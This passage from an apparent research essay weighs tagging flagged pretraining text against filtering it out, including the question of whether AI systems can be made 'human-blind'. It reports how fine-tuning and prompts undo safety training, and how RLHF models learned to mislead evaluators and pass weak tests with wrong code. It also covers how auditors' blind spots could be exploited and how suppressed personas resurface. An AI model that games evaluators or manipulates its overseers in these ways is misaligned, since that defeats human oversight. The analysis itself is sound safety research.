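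When O'Brien and colleagues rewarded the model for following formatting instructions as well as for giving bad advice, the instructions became a second, accidental tag. Without the token, the model was more misaligned when a question included similar instructions, such as ending each sentence with a particular word. Inoculation prompting barely had this problem. Any feature that regularly accompanies flagged text can become a tag for it, and a developer who controls the official tag may not know about the others.

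Filtered models also respond to information in a prompt, but they need more of it than the quarantine model did. *Deep Ignorance* tested its filtered models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions written from summaries of biology papers. The models lacked the knowledge to answer such questions unaided but did well when the prompt included the relevant summary, which meant that the person writing the prompt would already have the answer. In the quarantine model, one common word restored behaviour learned from thousands of conversations.

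Filtering offers less protection against unwanted manners and attitudes. The same researchers attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter assistants from Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary text and one on text filtered for harm. They put several examples of harmful requests and willing answers in the prompt. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable. A few examples of compliance may be enough to make such a model comply, since it can already answer questions.

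### Further training

Fine-tuning is a more demanding test than prompting because it can bring out information that no prompt has elicited. It also resembles how users routinely adapt published models.

*Deep Ignorance* trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The stricter of its two filters deleted every document that contained at least two words from a list of specialist biological terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The paper then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, over some 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted subjects. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text removed its effect but left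 the filtered models as ignorant as before.

The resistance has limits. Fine-tuning used less than a thousandth as much text as pretraining, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, and they report that the benchmark and datasets that supplied the text for their own attack cost more than $200,000. They also used test questions to measure knowledge, and did not measure the ability to do laboratory work.

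Filtering single tokens had a similar effect on medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold compute slowdown for their largest models, which have 1.8 billion parameters. This means that a fully trained filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removal should produce this kind of result, though the filtered model retained some medical knowledge.

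Rathi and Radford also tested whether developers could still control a filtered model by training it to refuse questions on the filtered subject. This training worked better on a token-filtered model than on an unfiltered one, but worse on a document-filtered model. They think the token-filtered model learns to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. That would let it refuse everything unfamiliar but not distinguish between two unfamiliar subjects. A model trained with a different tag for each subject should be able to distinguish them, because it has learned what text on each subject looks like.

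The experiments of Maini and colleagues tell a different story, because they concern willingness to help with harmful requests and not specialist knowledge. They gave each model the same kind of safety training, after which all of them refused nearly every harmful request. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no connection to safety, and tried the requests again:

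| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus riskier text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles about why certain things are harmful | 20.0% |
| The same, plus a harmfulness tag | about 8% |

The first row shows that the safety training was superficial. A little training on arithmetic can't have taught the model to help with fraud or violence, so safety training must have suppressed that ability without removing it. The second row shows that filtering alone didn't help, and may have hurt. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. It's also possible that their strict filter left a narrower range of text, which made the model easier to manipulate.

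The tag produced a large improvement, but the table doesn't allow a fair comparison between tagging and filtering. Maini and colleagues tested the tag only in combination with the rewritten text, the refusals and the articles. The tagged model's safety training also included some tagged harmful answers, unlike that of the other models. A low success rate shows that the model reliably stayed in its clean mode, but it may still have the other mode.

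Tags seem to work best when they are present from the start of pretraining. Maini and colleagues compared their model with one trained on the tag only from instruction tuning onward, and found that about 30% of harmful requests succeeded against that second model after the mathematics training. The second model also appears to have had standard pretraining, so the timing of the tag was probably not the only difference. Korbak and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. With tags throughout pretraining, their model's score for personal information fell to 0.0013. When they introduced human preferences only for the last 1.6 billion tokens, about half of the total, the score was 0.0018, and for the last 300 million it was 0.0023. After one round of hostile prompts, a model fine-tuned in this way reached a score that the fully tagged model reached only after ten rounds.

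*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the timing more systematically. The data and methods stayed fixed, while the safety measures began at the start of pretraining, or 20% or 60% of the way through. With standard decoding, training on safe text alone before introducing the other measures often gave the most robust models, especially after harmless fine-tuning. With decoding that steers away from unsafe text, it was better to introduce the measures from the start. Earlier measures also made it easier for simple classifiers to tell safe from harmful examples using the model's internal activity. This modestly supports the second premise, since a model that separates the two kinds of text more clearly has learned more about how they differ.

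### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have fine-tuned a tagged model and a filtered model that were otherwise alike. The closest is *Deep Ignorance*, which fine-tuned the two assistants it had also attacked with prompts, using 3,900 harmful requests with willing answers for about 1,200 steps. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the ordinary one. The test did not include the model that Maini and colleagues had trained with a harmfulness tag.

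A good comparison would train three models from one corpus, using the same classifier for tagging and filtering. The first would train on all the text without tags, the second on all the text with tags, and the third on only the text that the classifier passed. The filter should delete exactly the segments that carry the flagged tag in the second model's data. Otherwise the two methods would treat different text as unwanted, as they did in the experiment by Korbak and colleagues.

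The amount of training is harder to match. If all three models are trained on the same number of tokens, the filtered one needs extra or repeated clean text, and either could affect the result. If they are all trained once on the same clean text, the filtered model gets less training overall. Running both versions would show how much the choice matters.

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers would measure each model's loss on fresh flagged text, testing the tagged model with the flagged tag, the clean tag and no tag. They would also generate text under the flagged tag and compare it with real flagged text, for example with MAUVE. If the tagged model's loss under the flagged tag were close to the ordinary model's, the second premise would hold for that kind of text. A much higher loss would undermine the argument, because the model would have failed to learn the distribution its tag is supposed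 to select.

The researchers would then fine-tune the tagged and filtered models on growing amounts of flagged text, without tags, and record how fast the loss fell. A good summary of the result would be the number of tokens of flagged text the filtered model needs before it predicts such text as well as the tagged model did before fine-tuning. This number measures how much training data a developer saves anyone who later fine-tunes the model on flagged text, by tagging that text instead of filtering it out. The researchers should repeat the test after deleting the tag's embedding, and again after ordinary post-training.

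The results would depend heavily on the kind of text. A foreign language would be a good first test, because a classifier can recognise it almost perfectly, so missed documents would hardly affect the results. For specialist biology, I expect a wide gap, with the tagged model ready at once and the filtered one needing hundreds of millions of tokens. For rudeness the gap might be small, in which case tagging would protect almost as well as filtering.

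A small version would need little computation. Training a model the size of those used by Korbak and colleagues takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, or a few hours on one modern data-centre GPU. Their code and data are public. But such a small model contains hardly any knowledge of biology, so a test of specialist knowledge would need a model closer to the *Deep Ignorance* models, each of which took about 9,000 times as much computation.

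For safety designs that depend on a system having learned little about people, the flagged text would be text about people. Loss on that text would be too narrow a measure, because a system could predict gossip badly and still predict fairly well what its users want to hear. The test should also measure how well each model predicts what people would prefer, believe or approve of in situations that the fine-tuning text doesn't describe.

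## What human-blind designs require

A human model is information in an AI system that lets it predict what people think, prefer, approve of or do. Most methods for making AI systems safe add to that information, because they train the system on people's ratings, corrections or examples. A human-blind design instead bases its safety case on the system having no human model, or a very poor one. To build one, a developer could flag all text about people, train on everything and generate only under the clean tag. Whether that would be good enough depends on why the system needs to lack a human model.

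### Early designs

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, describes an AI system that carries out limited tasks for its user (a "genie") and is barred from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It could still be extremely good with material objects and technology. One version would notice when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about minds and hand it to an approved model. This requires a reliable way to detect whenever the system is modelling a human or anything humans partly affect, such as traffic or prices. Another version would use fixed, well-understood algorithms and have human monitors approve each new subject, though they could hardly keep up if the system proposed one every second.

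In STEM AI, a design Evan Hubinger described in 2020, developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would inspect the network's internal activity with transparency tools to check that it represents nothing beyond those problems. Hubinger hoped that such a system could fold proteins or develop nanotechnology without gaining much ability to deceive people. He also saw serious drawbacks. The system couldn't help with research on aligning AI with people, its inventions might make dangerous AI easier to build, and it could create other models that do represent the outside world.

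Restricting a STEM AI's training data limits what it can know, and the transparency check limits what it thinks about. A clean tag on a model trained on everything could at best replace the check, because the model has already learned from the data the restriction would exclude.

### Six reasons to avoid human models

The fullest case for human-blind designs is the one that Kumar and Garrabrant made in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They separate people's actual preferences, meaning what people would want on reflection, from procedures for evaluating those preferences, such as approval after a few minutes' thought. A human model, in their sense, captures the procedures. Their reasons for caution, with the three risks they list under "bugs" counted separately, fare differently under a tag:

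| Reason | What it concerns | What a reliable clean tag does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Outputs, and the knowledge that can shape them | May help, but guarantees nothing |
| Wrongly encoded values | What a faulty system knows | Nothing, and adds a new way to fail |
| Manipulation | What a misbehaving system knows | Nothing once the system gets round it |
| Threats from others | What the system's goals refer to | Little, because goals matter more than tags |
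| Mind crime | Which computations run | Helps in use, but not during training |
| Unexpected agents | Which computations run | May help a little |

None of the six concerns the outputs alone. That is already bad news for tagging, which controls outputs much better than anything else.

### The transit system and its auditors

Suppose developers ask an AI system to design the mass transit system for a new city. They test it on invented cities, then on stranger ones, and the designs look reasonable and come with arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these designs more if the system had no human model. A system that models only transit has little to base its designs on except what makes a design good. A system that also models its auditors can find bad designs that they would judge to be good, and these may be easier to find than good ones. They compare this to a student who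 studies past tests instead of the material, so that the teacher learns less from a higher score.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a question-answering model with a reward that imitated human evaluations of its arguments. People who had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage approved more answers after the training than before, though the model's accuracy barely improved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after. If half of all answers are right and people accept 80% of the right ones in both cases, these rates mean that an accepted answer is right 66% of the time before training and 55% after.

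The programming results show how a system can learn about its auditors without reading anything about them. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because their evaluators also relied on simple tests. Some of the model's incorrect programs then passed every test that evaluators wrote for them, though the model had never seen those tests. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The program that the model had written before this training passed 58.3%, and evaluators could see where it was wrong.

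Knowledge of people was probably not enough to make the models mislead them. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong, and they presumably started with just as much knowledge from pretraining. So a system's model of people may do little harm to an audit if nothing rewards the system for using it. This is the best argument for relying on a tag here, but it requires an objective measure of success, and for many designs nobody has one. A transit system has some objective measures, such as travel time and reliability, but how well it suits residents is harder to measure.

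People are easy to mislead when they have to rely on judgement. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had volunteers discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an AI adviser. After a run of wrong advice, an adviser still persuaded 48% of the volunteers who had not learned the right answers along the way, and 21% of those who had. A city gets this kind of feedback on its transit system only after building it. The advisers had instructions to argue for an assigned answer, so the figures are better evidence of how easily auditors can be misled than of how often an AI system would mislead them unprompted.

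### What a clean tag does to mutual information

Kumar and Garrabrant describe the audit problem in terms of mutual information. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits that learning $A$ reveals about $B$, and it is zero if the two are independent. They argue that a human model raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them.

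Let $J$ stand for how the auditors judge, $W$ for the model's weights, $c$ for the tag and $Y$ for the output. People's ways of judging influence what they write, the training text determines the weights, and the weights determine the output. No step in such a chain can add information about $J$. If the prompt gives nothing away about the auditors, then

$$I(Y;J \mid c) \le I(W;J)$$

Filtering lowers the right side of the inequality, and so lowers the limit on every output under every tag. Setting the clean tag doesn't change the right side. It may well lower the left side, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that.

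A low value on the left would be little comfort. Suppose, for example, that every transit design has eight parts and one serious flaw, and that the auditors overlook flaws in one particular part. To someone who knows nothing about the auditors, each part is equally likely to be their blind spot, so identifying it takes three bits of information. A system without this information puts the flaw in the blind spot 12.5% of the time, while a system that has it and always uses it gets every flaw past the auditors.

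Now suppose that a model learned from flagged text where the blind spot is, and that the clean tag keeps this information out of nine designs in ten. The flaw lands in the blind spot 10% + 90% × 12.5% of the time, or about 21%. The auditors miss 70% more flaws than they would if the model lacked this information, yet the mutual information between the flaw's position and the blind spot is only 0.04 bits. Because mutual information is an average, it can stay close to zero even when a system uses such information in a few cases. If those cases never came up in tests on invented cities, the tests would not detect this use.

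Knowledge from flagged text should affect clean outputs because it can help a model predict clean text. For example, consultants who write reports about track gauges and train frequencies tailor them to what they know planning committees look at. The training loss on these clean-tagged reports rewards a model for using anything in its weights that helps predict them, including what it learned about committees from flagged text.

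To measure whether clean outputs exploit the auditors' weaknesses, somebody would have to judge whether those outputs are good or only look good, which is the judgment already in doubt. Evidence that a system never received the information comes from its training data, which auditors can check without trusting the system's designs. Where filtering works, this makes it more useful to an auditor than any tag.

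Avoiding human models doesn't make an audit fully independent either. Developers who reject a bad design will change the system and try again, which favours whichever version eventually passes the audit, as Kumar and Garrabrant point out. They consider this pressure much weaker because it acts once per round of debugging rather than throughout the system's own search.

### Bugs and the people who could exploit them

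Developers may build a slightly different system from the one they intended, so Kumar and Garrabrant want every design close to the intended one to also be safe. If a system meant for a bounded task ends up maximising something without limit, they would rather it maximised solved puzzles than something connected to human preferences. The puzzle solver could still kill everyone by using up what people need to live, but a system with a distorted idea of human happiness might keep people alive in misery.

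OpenAI ran into a harmless version of this while fine-tuning GPT-2 on human ratings. A coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward, and also reversed a penalty in a way that kept the text natural. Raters had followed instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text. The failure depended on the model having good information about what people disliked.

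A tagged model does badly on this test. Changing one token turns the intended system into one with a full model of humans, and an ordinary bug can make a program omit the tag or insert the wrong one. Such a bug during generation cannot give a filtered model information it never learned. A mistake in the filter could expose the model to that information, but developers can search the training text for missed documents before training begins.

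Manipulation is a worse case of the same difficulty. A good psychological model of its operators would help a system hide its activity, break into other systems or mislead those operators, and Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". A critic replied that this sounds like magical thinking, since nobody would stop a police department from using a program to predict which crimes its detectives can solve just because that program is close to one that plans perfect crimes.

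Garrabrant explained the closeness better in a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind. He worried more that an overseer couldn't tell the two activities apart than that a system might shift from one to the other. He thought that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. An overseer of a human-blind system could therefore treat any sign of human modelling as an alarm.

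The alarm would go off constantly, even if it were built using tagged text as labelled examples of what to detect. A model that predicts clean text by human authors has reason to use what it knows about those authors, so its normal operation would include activity related to people. If the overseer lowered the alarm's sensitivity to allow for this, the alarm would have to make the distinction that Garrabrant thought hopeless.

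If an AI system cares about human values, other parties can gain leverage over it by threatening to harm people. This danger comes from the system's goals. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems gives blackmailers no reason to threaten people, even if its weights encode a lot about human suffering. Tagging therefore need not make the problem worse, but it does little to solve it, because a tag selects text and doesn't determine what an agent built on the model will pursue. One commenter questioned whether this risk should count as a bug, since anyone with goals is open to threats. The system could also make threats itself, in which case it would matter a great deal whether it knew what people fear.

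### Simulated people and unexpected agents

"Mind crime" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of morally relevant beings inside a computation. If a system models people in enough detail, the models might share whatever makes people matter, such as the ability to suffer. Because this concern is about which computations run, a reliable tag would help somewhat by keeping encoded authors inactive.

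Training weakens this defence, because the network also has to predict every flagged passage. If predicting a frightened person's words well enough could ever amount to simulating that person's fear, it would happen during training, across all the flagged text, before anyone set a clean tag. Whether predicting a fixed text one token at a time could count as running a simulated person is debatable, but so is whether generating text could, since the network does the same computation and only the source of its input differs. Filtering out the flagged text would avoid the computations on it, but with either method the network would still have to predict the words of the people who wrote the clean text.

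Arbital also mentions a stricter safeguard, a "nonperson predicate", which would certify that a computation is not a person. It would have to resist loopholes and still approve enough computations for the system to work. Nobody has built one. If somebody did, it would address mind crime directly, without tags or filters.

The last worry is that a system trained to predict people, who pursue goals, is more likely to develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think the increase in risk is small. A tag could reduce it further if such parts ran only under the flagged tag. But there is no particular reason to expect this, because a subsystem that helps predict goal-directed authors is just as useful for predicting a mathematician looking for a proof.

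### Human models in puzzles, code and proofs

Tags and filters both depend on a classifier that can find the text that teaches a system about people. Kumar and Garrabrant doubt that one can, since even abstract puzzles carry information about whoever designed them. Chess is a clean test of this concern because a record of moves contains no words about people.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small models on 16 million games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. The larger model had 50 million parameters and was given no information about who was playing or how good they were. Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared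 with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights. The model also seemed to use this estimate of skill. When Karvonen shifted its internal activity towards low skill, its win rate against a chess program fell from 69.6% to 11.9%. In games that began with 20 random moves, a shift towards high skill raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

The model learned to estimate skill because weak and strong players make different moves, so estimating a player's skill helps it predict the next character. Much simpler methods can recover the same information. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used a separate statistical model for each skill level and assigned each game to the level whose model gave its moves the highest probability.

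An estimate of chess strength is a human model by the definition above, because it helps predict what a person will do and which mistakes to expect, though it is much simpler than a model of what a planning committee will approve. Code, proofs and engineering reports reveal much more about their human authors than lists of moves do. Tagging text about people would leave all of these under the clean tag, and filtering out such text would leave them in the corpus.

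Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, considered a similar plan for a different problem. A system trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly. Hiding information about people would make that prediction harder and might push the system towards honesty. Christiano rejected the plan, partly because human artifacts inevitably reveal how people reason and which concepts they find natural, and the training answers would reveal still more. He compared it to "security through obscurity", protecting a computer system by keeping its workings secret, and expected the plan to do worse as systems became better at working things out.

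As with biology and medicine, filtering may remove detailed knowledge about people that a model can learn only from texts that state it, such as the findings of persuasion research, a laboratory's security procedures or a particular official's voting record. It probably can't remove general knowledge that is implicit in everything people write, such as the fact that readers skim long reports and dislike admitting mistakes. If developers later train the filtered model on human ratings, it will also learn about the people who gave them.

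A stricter filter leaves less text but doesn't change this pattern. It may even leave the system with a mostly implicit model of humans, which is harder to find. Data that people didn't produce are a better starting point. A program can learn chess or Go by playing itself, and Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in virtual worlds that a program generates. People still choose the game and write the program, but that reveals far less about people than millions of human games would.

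### Usefulness and oversight

Shah thinks human-blind designs give up too much usefulness. He starts from the enormous number of ways a system could behave, and argues that each bit of information about what people want halves that number. Twenty bits narrow a million possibilities to about one. The most useful system has the most bits and interprets them correctly, so it already understands people very well. If he is right, human-blind systems can be useful only up to a limit, and somebody else will build the more useful kind.

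The argument is strong for a personal assistant and weaker for a theorem prover. A program can check a proof without human input, so people can direct a very large search with only the few bits needed to specify the theorem. Shah largely accepts this. He told Garrabrant that the amount of human modelling depends mainly on the task, and that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is scientific work that needs little of it. But he would bet that a system can't be trained to reason well about science in general without learning from people how to reason. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is hard to turn a vague wish into an exact specification without a human model, and that it isn't obvious how superhuman theorem proving would lead to a good future.

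A developer who avoids human models also loses much of the ability to supervise how a system thinks. People can judge a physics result by whether it is correct, but their feedback on the reasoning behind it reflects human ideas of good reasoning, so the system will learn about people from it. Shah guessed, with a number he said he had made up, that such feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, whereas in a marketing system it might add 1%. Without feedback on its reasoning, a system has to discover how to reason by something like evolution, and may reason in ways that nobody understands.

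Garrabrant replied that these are different kinds of risk. He was unsure which was worse, and thought that researchers had neglected one of them. Shah considered a blind science system the lower risk while it is only somewhat smarter than people. He was much more afraid of a vastly smarter one, because a system that seeks more resources would benefit from studying whoever controls them, and could learn quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on blindness forever. A commenter on Arbital argued more harshly that something is already deeply wrong with a system if it is safe only until it starts thinking about people.

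These objections count against human-blind designs in general. None of them makes a tag a better way to build one.

### A limit on recoverable information

Kumar and Garrabrant want the mutual information between a system's knowledge and human preferences to be low. Nobody can measure this literally, because developers can't repeat the training in many worlds where people are different, as noted in a comment published with Christiano's post. Garrabrant later said that he hadn't meant mutual information as the actual metric. Some shared information is also harmless. For example, good auditors and a good designer both know that trains shouldn't collide.

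The same comment suggests a more practical version, in which an adversary examines the model's internal states and tries to extract facts that the model isn't supposed to have. The difficulty is that the adversary mustn't know these facts already, or its success would prove nothing. Comparing the system with a reference model gets round this. Let $W$ be the system's weights, and $W_0$ the weights of an equally large model that learned only from data free of human influence, such as self-play and simulated physics. Let $A_B$ be the set of attacks within a budget $B$, where an attack can be a tag, a prompt, a probe or a modest amount of fine-tuning. Finally, let $S$ be the accuracy that an attack achieves on new questions about what people would believe, prefer, approve of or do. The requirement is then

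$$\max_{a \in A_B}\big[S(a, W) - S(a, W_0)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

No prompt and no modest amount of training should recover much more about people from the system than from a reference model that never had the chance to learn about them. Subtracting the reference model's score removes whatever the attacker supplied. Both models must be able to handle the questions, and the reference model can't read English, so the questions would need a form such as choices between numbered designs. The budget has to be finite because enough training would teach any capable system about people. No published work proposes values for $B$ or $\varepsilon$, and they would depend on the purpose. For example, auditors might accept a system that can estimate chess ratings, but not one that can predict which pages of a report they will skip.

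This test is stricter than the removal test of Lee and colleagues, which doesn't account for what the remaining text implies. A human-blind design has to account for those implications. Passing the test would be weaker evidence if developers had trained the system against the adversary, because the system might have learned to obscure information it still contains. The test is therefore more trustworthy when developers use it only for measurement.

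A tagged model fails as soon as the attacker sets the flagged tag, which takes one token. A model trained on data with text about people filtered out might pass the test on questions that need specific facts, but would probably fail on many that need only a general sense of how people think. A system trained on self-play or simulated physics has the best chance of passing, but the test covers only what is in its weights when it is tested. If its operators then let it read their messages or watch how they react to its designs, it can start learning about them immediately.

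## The case for keeping flagged text under a tag

A conditionally trained model can't be human-blind, because it has learned from the flagged text. Some researchers recommend tags for that reason. Roger Dearnaley made the fullest case in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* (2023), which he wrote after reading about the experiment by Korbak and colleagues. "P(DOOM)" is his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

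### Dearnaley's proposal

Dearnaley starts from the view that a language model simulates authors, so making it safe means controlling which authors it can simulate in any context. A prompt asking for an honest assistant can't do this reliably, because liars also claim to be honest, and helpful characters in stories often turn out to be impostors.

Dearnaley would instead have classifiers mark deceit, power-seeking, criminality and similar behaviour in the pretraining text, each with its own pair of start and end tags. The program that draws tokens would start inside a good passage and block any tag that ends it or opens a bad one. Dearnaley accepts that the model simulated badly behaved authors during pretraining, but argues that with the tags blocked, such an author "never gets summoned in the first place", so nobody has to outwit one. In the terms used earlier, the model encodes these authors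 but they are never active.

Operators could also allow a tag in some settings and block it in others. A tool for novelists might write furious dialogue, while a customer service bot could be prevented from starting an angry passage, whatever the customer wrote. The program could change these settings partway through a text, or make a tag less likely without forbidding it. Deleting the angry text instead of tagging it would remove these options.

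Dearnaley proposes this for systems up to roughly human ability. He doubts it would fully extend to a superintelligent system that could invent kinds of misbehaviour nobody had tagged, and he expects skilled jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety measures) to remain hard to stop. Within those limits, his claim that the model isn't simulating a bad author depends on accurate tags, a model with no goals of its own, and an operator who controls decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text.

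### Accurate tags

Dearnaley argues that labelling old text should be easier than catching a clever AI system in a lie, because the people who wrote the text can't adapt to the classifier. The labelling also takes a manageable amount of compute. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token and reading takes about two, so a model that labels the training text for a successor of its own size needs about a third of the successor's training compute. A smaller classifier trained to copy the model's labels would need less.

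Skilful deceit leaves few signs, so a classifier can miss most of it. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 sentences are deceitful, 40 of them clumsily and 10 skilfully, and that the classifier catches 38 of the clumsy ones and 2 of the skilful ones. Deceitful sentences make up 5% of the corpus but only about 1% of the text tagged clean, while the share of them that are skilful rises from 20% to 80%. Given the clean tag, the model therefore simulates an author who lies less often but is harder to catch. A filter built on the same classifier would leave the same sentences in place, so this problem is no reason to prefer deletion.

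One reader objected that a model unable to write bad text couldn't warn anyone about a danger. Dearnaley replied that the classifier should flag acts of deceit but not mentions of them. If Alice honestly says that Bob is lying, the classifier should not flag her sentence, and a model restricted to unflagged text could still give the same warning. This answers the objection but weakens his main claim, because a model writing as an honest author quoting a swindler has to simulate the swindler too.

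### A model without goals

Dearnaley describes the model as a predictor with no interest in deceiving or fighting its operator. This is plausible for a pretrained model but less safe to assume after reinforcement learning. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning led a model to invent a substitute for its missing token.

Blocking the bad tag can also work badly on a model with no goals. For example, a model may be continuing a quarrel at a point where, in similar training text, the next sentence was flagged 999 times in 1,000. The block makes the model write the rare unflagged kind of sentence, which it has seen very few examples of. The model therefore has the fewest clean examples to learn from in the contexts where the block matters most.

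### Control of decoding

An operator who controls decoding controls the tags, but users write much of the context, and it is hard to predict which contexts will bring back flagged behaviour. One experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) used models that had learned a Hitler persona under a system prompt meant to contain it. The persona came back under a similar prompt ("When roleplaying, be funny!"), one with the opposite meaning ("Never adopt any unexpected characters"), and apparently unrelated prompts that shared only a few words with the original. O'Brien and colleagues found that models often still gave misaligned answers under a negated version of the prompt containing the quarantine token, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

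Wording is a poor guide to these triggers, but the model's internal activity may be a better one. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts that recover more of the suppressed behaviour produce activity closer to that of the training context. An operator could use this to look for dangerous prompts before release. Changes to training may also reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues found that including reasoning traces in the training data cut misalignment under the original prompt from 18.4% to 3.1% in one model, DeepSeek-V3.1. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests training a model to answer with the restored prompt as it does without it. If that worked on a tag, it would suppress the flagged distribution, and the operator would lose the ability to turn that distribution on with the tag, which made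 tagging attractive.

All of these experiments introduced the context during later training. Dearnaley suspects that control learned throughout pretraining will be stronger, and he may be right. Even so, the evidence only supports the view that a well-run block makes flagged authors rare, which is a weaker claim than his.

### What the flagged text teaches

The main claimed benefit of tagging is that the model learns to recognise bad behaviour. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this requires bad examples. They took OLMo, a model with about a billion parameters whose pretraining text had been filtered for toxicity, and replaced about 5% of its last 4 billion training tokens with Reddit discussions that had failed the filter. They then trained linear probes to detect toxic comments from the model's internal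 activity. Detection improved when they added the toxic sentences from those discussions, but not when they added only the harmless ones. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still recognised medical text well, which suggests that some subjects need less exposure.

The best detection came from a method that neither tags the toxic sentences nor deletes them. It leaves them in the text but drops them from the loss:

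$$L = -\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{clean}} \log q(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The context $x_{<i}$ still includes toxic tokens, so the model has to interpret them to predict the clean tokens that follow, but it is never trained to predict the toxic tokens themselves. A model trained this way detected toxicity better than one trained normally on the same text, and did not generate more toxic text. A developer who only wants a model to recognize flagged text can therefore use this method instead of tags, without teaching the model to write such text. The method wouldn't suit a human-blind design, because the model would still learn whatever in the text about people helped it predict the rest.

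Keeping flagged text can also preserve general ability, which filtering reduced in two of the three experiments by Korbak and colleagues. Kyle O'Brien, who led the quarantine-token study, expects that models would become much worse at reasoning about misaligned AI if developers deleted discussions of it. They would then be less useful for alignment research and would give policymakers and the public poor advice about the risks of superintelligence. He prefers to keep the text and add many examples of well-behaved AI systems. He also hopes that special tokens could tie the assistant to a persona unrelated to the AI systems described in its training data. Another researcher agreed that this should work in theory, but expected the earlier training data to influence the new persona anyway.

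Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples reduced misaligned choices far more than deletion did, which supports O'Brien's preference. His worry about ignorance is a prediction, but a plausible one, because a model can hardly explain a debate it has never read.

### The tag's probability as a warning

A model that predicts its own tags computes a probability for the bad tag before the program sets it to zero. Dearnaley suggests recording that number as a "warning light". For a model at the minimum of its loss, this probability equals the share of training texts with the same opening in which the classifier flagged what came next. If it is usually 1% and jumps to 60% after a user's message, the operator can stop the model before it writes anything, which is earlier than a classifier that reads only finished output could detect a problem.

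Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, built a similar signal by fine-tuning three small assistants to predict a special token during harmful answers. A second loss term kept the text after the token as it would otherwise have been. They counted an answer as detected once the token's probability passed 0.001 for two of the models and 0.01 for the third. Because these thresholds are so low, a program that waited for the model to write the token would miss most of the warnings. The signal also worked in conversations longer than those in the training data. When a conversation began harmlessly, the token's probability stayed low until a harmful request arrived and then rose sharply.

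Tagging would provide this signal without extra fine-tuning, but only if the tags count towards the loss. One tag per sentence provides the signal only between sentences, while tags at random positions, as Maini and colleagues use, can provide it at any token. The signal measures what the context makes likely, not whether anyone means harm, so a crime novelist would trigger it as often as a criminal.

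Dearnaley also proposes that developers have the trained model retag a sample of its pretraining data and compare its tags with the classifier's. Disagreements may reveal mistakes in either. He is more cautious about using the classifiers' classifications of a model's output as a reward in reinforcement learning, because the model could learn to fool them.

### A switch that others can use

Several readers of Dearnaley's post worried about the switch. One called it a "waluigi switch", after the evil counterpart of the video-game character Luigi, and thought it risky to have a switch anybody could turn on while the model is running. Another pointed out that a bug or a leak of the weights could produce a system as misaligned as its tags allow.

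Dearnaley replied that reproducing misbehaviour on demand is useful for testing safety measures, provided that the model is securely contained. But he conceded that it "would seem unwise" to release the weights of a model with a criminality tag, since criminals could turn the behaviour on. He suggested distilling such a model into one with the behaviour permanently off, which might be safe to release but would be poor at writing crime fiction. More generally, he would permanently disable behaviours that almost nobody should turn on and leave the rest switchable.

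His concession separates two deployments that the original argument treats alike:

| | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | The operator sets them | Anyone with a copy sets them |
| Warning signal | The operator can stop the output | A user can ignore it |
| Hostile prompts | The operator can screen them | Nobody has to screen them |
| Further training | Possible only if the operator offers it | Unrestricted |
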